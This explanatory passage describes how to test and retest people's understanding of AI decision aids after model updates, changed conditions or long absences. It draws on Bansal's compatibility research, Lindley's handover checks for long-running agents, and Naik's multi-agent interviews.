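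The example also shows that a high score can be misleading, because all 20 errors concern elderly patients, whom the doctor no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues define a stricter standard, under which an update is locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where she trusts the aid and the old version was right. A tester can apply this standard by calculating the score only for cases that operators usually accept. If 400 of the 1,000 patients are elderly and the old version was right about all of them, the score for that group is 380 ÷ 400, or 95%, so one elderly patient in 20 now gets a wrong rating that nobody will check.

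Neither measure counts the opposite problem, unnecessary checking. The new version makes no errors on younger patients, but the doctor will keep checking every one of them until someone tells her about the change.

### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in Marvin's game. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects, and an update then raised its accuracy to 85% for the remaining 75. The error boundary stayed the same for one group. It shrank for another, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update added no new errors. It moved for the third group, and Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly.

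Compatible updates raised players' scores, but players given the incompatible update scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version of Marvin, the AI, because they lost 16 cents for each mistake they made while learning when the new version was wrong.

The comparison with the old Marvin is limited because it relies on an estimate. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, explains that no group played all 150 rounds without an update. The researchers extended the results of an earlier experiment, assuming that players had stopped improving by round 75. If players would have kept improving, the experiment understates the harm from the incompatible update and overstates the benefit of the compatible ones. The players could also recover quickly because they saw the result of every choice, whereas a doctor would take much longer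 to notice that anything had changed.

Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. Few real updates add so much data at once, so these scores may be worse than a hospital would typically see.

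Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version to minimise

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors and *D* is the same penalty applied only to cases the old version got right. A larger *λ* makes new errors more costly. In all three domains, the researchers could make updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though pushing compatibility further did reduce accuracy.

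The alternative is to retrain the operators, which takes less explanation when the update is more compatible. Bansal sees three obstacles to relying on retraining alone: updates may come too often, they may change too many things at once, and developers may be unable to describe the changes in terms people understand.

### When to retest

An update to the AI is the most obvious reason to retest operators, but other events can also make a pass out of date. The table lists four proposed triggers for retesting.

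| Trigger | What to do first | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Run both versions on the same saved cases | Cases with new errors that operators would usually accept |
| The aid moves to new conditions, such as another hospital or terrain | Measure its accuracy there | Statements that are no longer true |
| An operator returns after a long absence | List the changes she has missed | Every safety-critical statement |
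| Someone makes a surprising error | Check for rival causes, such as overload | The suspected false belief, in her and in her colleagues |

The tester should compare each new version with the one on which the operator passed, not with the version just before it. Five updates in a row, each scoring 98% for compatibility with the previous version, could together lower compatibility with the original to about 90%. The comparison is also useful for systems that keep learning while in use, which have no release date to trigger a retest. A tester could run the saved cases every month and retest operators when the score falls below a set level.

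A true statement about an AI can become false when conditions change, even if the software stays the same. An aid that is right on about three missions in four on dry plains may do much worse in mountains, where more conditions affect each route. The tester has to correct the reference description before retesting anyone, or operators will pass by repeating outdated figures.

The length of absence that triggers a retest should depend on local evidence. For example, a hospital could give doctors a short test when they return after one, three or six months away, and set the limit at the length of absence where scores on the safety-critical statements start to drop.

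The surprising error may also come from the AI aid. If the aid fails in a way that the reference description doesn't mention, every operator who passed has the same gap in their understanding, however high their score. Retesting only the operator who encountered the failure would not show that the others share the gap.

A retest does not have to repeat the whole examination. In one experiment that Bansal reports, players described when they thought Marvin was wrong, and those who described its error boundary correctly scored highest. Asking operators "On which patients does the aid now make mistakes?" a week after an update takes a minute and would show whether the announcement had reached them. It would not show whether they act on the answer, so safety-critical changes still need test cases.

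### Agents that work for hours or days

An operator's understanding of an AI agent that works for days can go out of date before the job is finished, even if nobody updates the software. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle of building, losing and rebuilding a shared understanding, based on three groups at work.

The first was a scientific team that kept its notes, definitions and plans in a repository for both people and agents. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Three members gave three different answers to one question, revealing a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But much of the discussion that settled such points never went into the repository, and when one member passed on an agent's analysis, it often lacked the reasons the next person needed.

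Members of the second group, a machine-learning team, believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood it slightly differently, and they often found this out only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. The third case was the researchers' own workspace, which held written goals and 186 meeting transcripts. Agents consulted the goals first, but people's intentions had often changed without anyone updating the file.

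Not all of these differences matter. Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating on "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a plan or goal that may be out of date, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Examples include handing work over and returning to it after a break. These are good times for a tester to run a short check.

Suppose an agent spends three days booking places for discharged patients on the hospital's follow-up programme, with a written goal of filling every place. On the second day, the ward decides to reserve ten places for elderly patients. Nobody changes the goal. When the doctor in charge hands over to a colleague that evening, the colleague could answer four questions before the agent continues:

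- What is the agent trying to achieve?
- What has changed since it received that goal?
- Which of its next steps would be hard to reverse?
- Who has checked its work so far?

The tester should compare the answers with the ward's current decisions as well as the agent's files. A doctor who says "fill every place" agrees with the agent, but both are out of date because the ward has since changed that decision.

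Tests for jobs that involve several agents need further questions. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who were early users of multi-agent tools. The developers pictured the agents as teams with roles such as assistant and reviewer, and reported that errors spread from one agent to another and that agents got stuck in unproductive loops. An operator who pictures a team may expect a "reviewer" agent to be as independent as a human colleague, and not realise that it can share the first agent's mistake. A tester could plant an error that both agents miss and see whether the operator checks the result herself.

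Checks at handover are a reasonable proposal, but there is no direct evidence yet that they prevent mistakes. Lindley and colleagues have not tested their framework prospectively, and they studied only small groups doing office and research work with software agents. They also warn that keeping people informed takes effort, and a doctor who faces four questions every hour will soon answer without thinking. A hospital could test this by using the check in a random half of its handovers and comparing how many of the agent's later actions staff had to reverse in each half.
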